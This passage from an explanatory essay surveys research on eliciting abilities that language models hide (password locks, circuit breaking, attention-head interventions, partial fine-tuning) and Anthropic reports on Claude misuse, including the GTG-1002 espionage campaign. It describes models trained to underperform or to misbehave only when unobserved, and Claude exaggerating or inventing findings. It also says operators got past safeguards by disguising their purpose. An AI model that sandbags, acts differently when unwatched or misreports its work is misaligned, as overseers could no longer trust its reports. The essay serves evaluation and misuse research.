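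The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to tell right answers from wrong ones. It recovered most of the ability to write code and explain faults. In maths it did much worse when the locked model was imitating a very weak model, because the locked model hardly ever produced a right answer to reward.

These failures suggest that knowledge of the field matters as much as skill with models. An adversary with expertise in the field could write good demonstrations, or at least recognise a correct answer, while a beginner often could do neither. Even an expert may struggle once a model's ability exceeds their own.

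Greenblatt and colleagues warn that real hidden abilities may be harder to recover than the ones they tested, because they had trained their models to be especially good at the locked tasks. In a small experiment, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many demonstrations as models locked later. The main experiments also used models that were small even for 2024.

In one respect, an unadvertised ability is easier to find than the ones in these experiments, because it isn't locked. But the researchers had the advantage of already knowing which ability they were looking for and having sample problems ready, so their results don't measure how often an expert would think to look.

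### Newer ways to uncover what a model hides

In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) hid abilities with both an ordinary password lock and circuit breaking, a form of training that disrupts the model's internal processing. Here, the disruption occurred when the password was missing.

In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) tried to recover abilities hidden in both ways. They also tested ordinary models they had told to give wrong answers. They examined each model's attention heads, which combine information from different parts of a text. Heads that worked closely together when a model answered honestly were less closely connected when it underperformed.

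Switching off the heads that had changed most restored some of the missing ability in the models told to answer wrongly. It lowered their accuracy on honest answers by at most 1.25 percentage points. Niyigaba and colleagues then used correct demonstrations to train small adjustments to those heads. The table gives the percentage of questions that some of the models answered correctly after different treatments. The rows come from different tests, so figures are comparable only within a row.

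| Model and how it hid its ability | Five examples in the prompt | Full fine-tuning | Training selected heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B, told to answer wrongly | 15.6 | 68.1 | 71.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, told to answer wrongly | 73.0 | 63.6 | 70.3 |
| Mistral base model, password lock | 57.8 | 28.2 | 52.3 |
| Mistral instruction-tuned model, circuit breaking | 28.1 | 29.4 | 39.2 |

In the second and third rows, putting five solved examples in the prompt worked better than either kind of training, and anyone who can type can do it. But the same method lowered Mistral-24B's score from 24.3% to 15.6%, so a tester who had tried only prompting would have badly underestimated that model.

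Fine-tuning also recovered much less from the password-locked model than Greenblatt and colleagues' results suggest. But the tests were multiple-choice, and Greenblatt's team had needed hundreds of demonstrations for such questions. A few demonstrations can't be relied on to undo every lock.

In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) looked for hidden tendencies instead of hidden abilities. For example, any capable model can write that it has run a program when it hasn't, but only some models tend to do so unasked. They trained a small share of a model's parameters (the numbers that training changes) on examples of the behaviour. They reasoned that a model would learn the behaviour faster if it already had the tendency.

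They first tried this on five models they had trained to misbehave only when told that nobody would review their answers. One stopped warning users about obvious dangers. Ten prompting techniques failed to distinguish these models from harmless ones, but the partial training distinguished all five.

Kane and colleagues also tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model. An earlier large-scale search had found prompts that made it falsely claim to have run code, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. Training 5% of the adjustable parameters produced 64% as much false claiming as training all of them, but none of the other two behaviours.

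This method needs examples of the behaviour, so it too works only for someone who suspects what the hidden behaviour is. Kane and colleagues haven't established how often it gives false alarms or misses hidden behaviour.

### What outside users can change

The researchers in all these experiments could retrain the models, and Niyigaba and colleagues also had to record and alter what happened inside them. That usually requires a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI do not release the weights of their strongest models.

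Some companies sell fine-tuning as a service, where customers supply examples but don't see the weights. Kane and colleagues think such a service, with some changes, could support their method. Each of their runs on smaller models took 14 to 89 minutes on a single high-end chip, so cost wouldn't stop a determined group that had the access the method requires.

The experiments therefore apply most to developers, official testers and users of open-weight models, and much less to someone who rents access to Claude or ChatGPT. Greenblatt and colleagues say their locked models are a poor test of prompting because they made no special effort to protect the models against it.

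A user without a model's weights can still build software scaffolding around it, as happened in the best-documented case of misuse by a skilled group.

### The GTG-1002 campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude to break into organisations' computers. It named the group GTG-1002 and concluded that the Chinese state sponsored it. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and confirms that the group got into a handful of them.

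The group's operators built a framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which can write code and run commands. A human chose the target. Copies of Claude then mapped the target's systems, looked for weaknesses and wrote code to exploit them. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. After a break-in, Claude tested stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by its value to intelligence officers. The operators got past Claude's safeguards by disguising the purpose of the work.

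Based on the speed, number and pattern of requests, Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work. But Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the operators had to check its claims. For instance, it reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as a discovery.

Most of the tools were standard open-source programs that security testers use. Anthropic writes that the group's own development work "focused on integration rather than novel capabilities". Claude's skill at writing and running code was also public knowledge, since Anthropic was selling a product based on it. The group worked out for itself how to combine these parts into a largely automatic attack. Anthropic had expected such abilities to develop, but remarked on how quickly they did so at scale.

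GTG-1002 is therefore good evidence that a skilled group can get more out of a model than its developer has shown the public. It is weaker evidence about what happens when a developer doesn't publicize an ability, because the group started from one that Anthropic advertised.

Anthropic's report also made the group's approach much better known. MITRE, an organisation that catalogues hacking techniques, now has an entry on the campaign. Ten months after the report, Anthropic wrote that the approach had spread to every class of offender it investigated. People can download attack frameworks that do much the same thing, so we can't tell how much the publicity contributed to the spread.

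### Mostly familiar uses

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. The most common use of Claude, found in 560 accounts (67%), was developing malware, which is ordinary programming for a bad purpose. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used it to move from one machine to another inside a victim's network.

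GTG-1002 used 30 of the techniques in MITRE's catalogue, compared with 16 for the median account. Guru and colleagues gave it the highest possible risk score, although dozens of accounts they rated as medium risk used at least as many techniques. They attribute the difference in scores to how the group linked the steps together.

This count would be a poor way to discover a new kind of misuse, because Guru and colleagues sorted everything into MITRE's existing categories. They acknowledge that MITRE has no category for an AI system that runs an attack by itself.

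Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. Most offenders used abilities that millions of people use at work. A French advertising agency had Claude write and rewrite at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages for some 70 fake news sites, though few real readers seem to have noticed them. A group in Yemen used Claude in place of software engineers on a guided rocket, whose test launch apparently failed. Anthropic writes of the hacking cases that "the attacks themselves are familiar" and that none depended on an entirely new technique.

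Some offenders did use Claude to find things nobody else knew. A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates had it search security products around the clock for undiscovered flaws. One of the group's searches produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. By April 2026 Anthropic had publicly announced that its models could find such flaws, but it doesn't say when the students began. They may have read about this use or thought of it themselves.

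### What detected cases leave out

These reports cover only people Anthropic caught using Claude, so they leave out anyone who runs an open-weight model at home. Guru and colleagues also analyzed only the accounts with enough detail to classify.

Skilled people are probably under-represented too. Anthropic observes that offenders who openly state a harmful aim are often not very sophisticated, while more capable ones make their requests look innocent. Someone who has discovered an ability nobody else knows about might need only a few innocent-looking requests to use it.

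Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases for its September report, which means they aren't typical. Even these cases relied on familiar attacks, so the other misuse that Anthropic detected was probably no more inventive.

Developers' records could show whether an announcement attracts misusers. They could also show whether skilled groups try a hazardous ability before anyone has mentioned it in public. If these groups often do, keeping quiet about the ability isn't enough to stop them. Anthropic's reports don't compare attempts made before and after an ability is mentioned publicly.

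### Whether adversaries would find the abilities anyway

The claim is most convincing for state groups. They have the staff and patience to experiment, and have built elaborate systems around models they can only rent. Anthropic's September report describes Russian-speaking spies whose AI agents checked whether security products had detected the group's malware and, if so, rewrote it until it was no longer recognised. People who can set this up can surely find an ability that a help page leaves out.

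Even so, we can't infer from a few successful groups what share of state groups would succeed, and nobody has measured it. As in the earlier invented calculation, it can matter a great deal if even a few skilled adversaries miss an ability. Al-Qaeda, which was not a state but was also organised and persistent, had at first overlooked biological weapons, by Zawahiri's account.

Criminal groups seem to depend more on methods that others have already worked out. Anthropic investigated several operators it suspects of belonging to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money. The operators often gave Claude a general goal, such as finding out what a stolen password would open, and let it work out the details. Many didn't fully understand the systems they were stealing from. Others used attack frameworks that anyone can download.

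Keeping quiet about a hazardous ability may delay criminals like these until someone shares or sells a method. After that, the others need little skill. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold ransomware that AI had written. His customers didn't need to know how to get a model to write it.

Criminals also look for better models. One Russian-speaking criminal tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased version of Claude, and attacked about thirty AI companies in four days. Every attempt to reach the model failed. The case suggests that restricting access can hold back even someone who knows a stronger model exists.

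The evidence is thinnest for lone experts. The September report describes a French-speaking activist who attacked 42 organisations linked to European politics and got into at least 14. The activist used Claude to write an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a popular program for running websites. But Anthropic presents this as a case of AI turning a low-level hacker into a dangerous one. If that is right, it is better evidence of how much Claude can help amateurs than of what experts discover.

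CyberScoop summarised the report as saying that AI had removed the skill advantage of state hackers over lone criminals. Guru and colleagues' figures partly support this, since an account holder's technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of their risk score (0.28, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). But the score is Anthropic's own, and it measures how worrying a case is, not how well someone draws out a model's abilities.

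Expertise in a subject doesn't guarantee much help from a model either. Anthropic describes a researcher who exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about adapting bird flu to mammals, though it doesn't claim the researcher meant harm. Safeguards on stronger models left only older, weaker ones available for this work, and Anthropic judged that these models gave mainly clerical help with data analysis and planning. The researcher knew what to ask for, so not publicizing Claude's biology skills would have made no difference.
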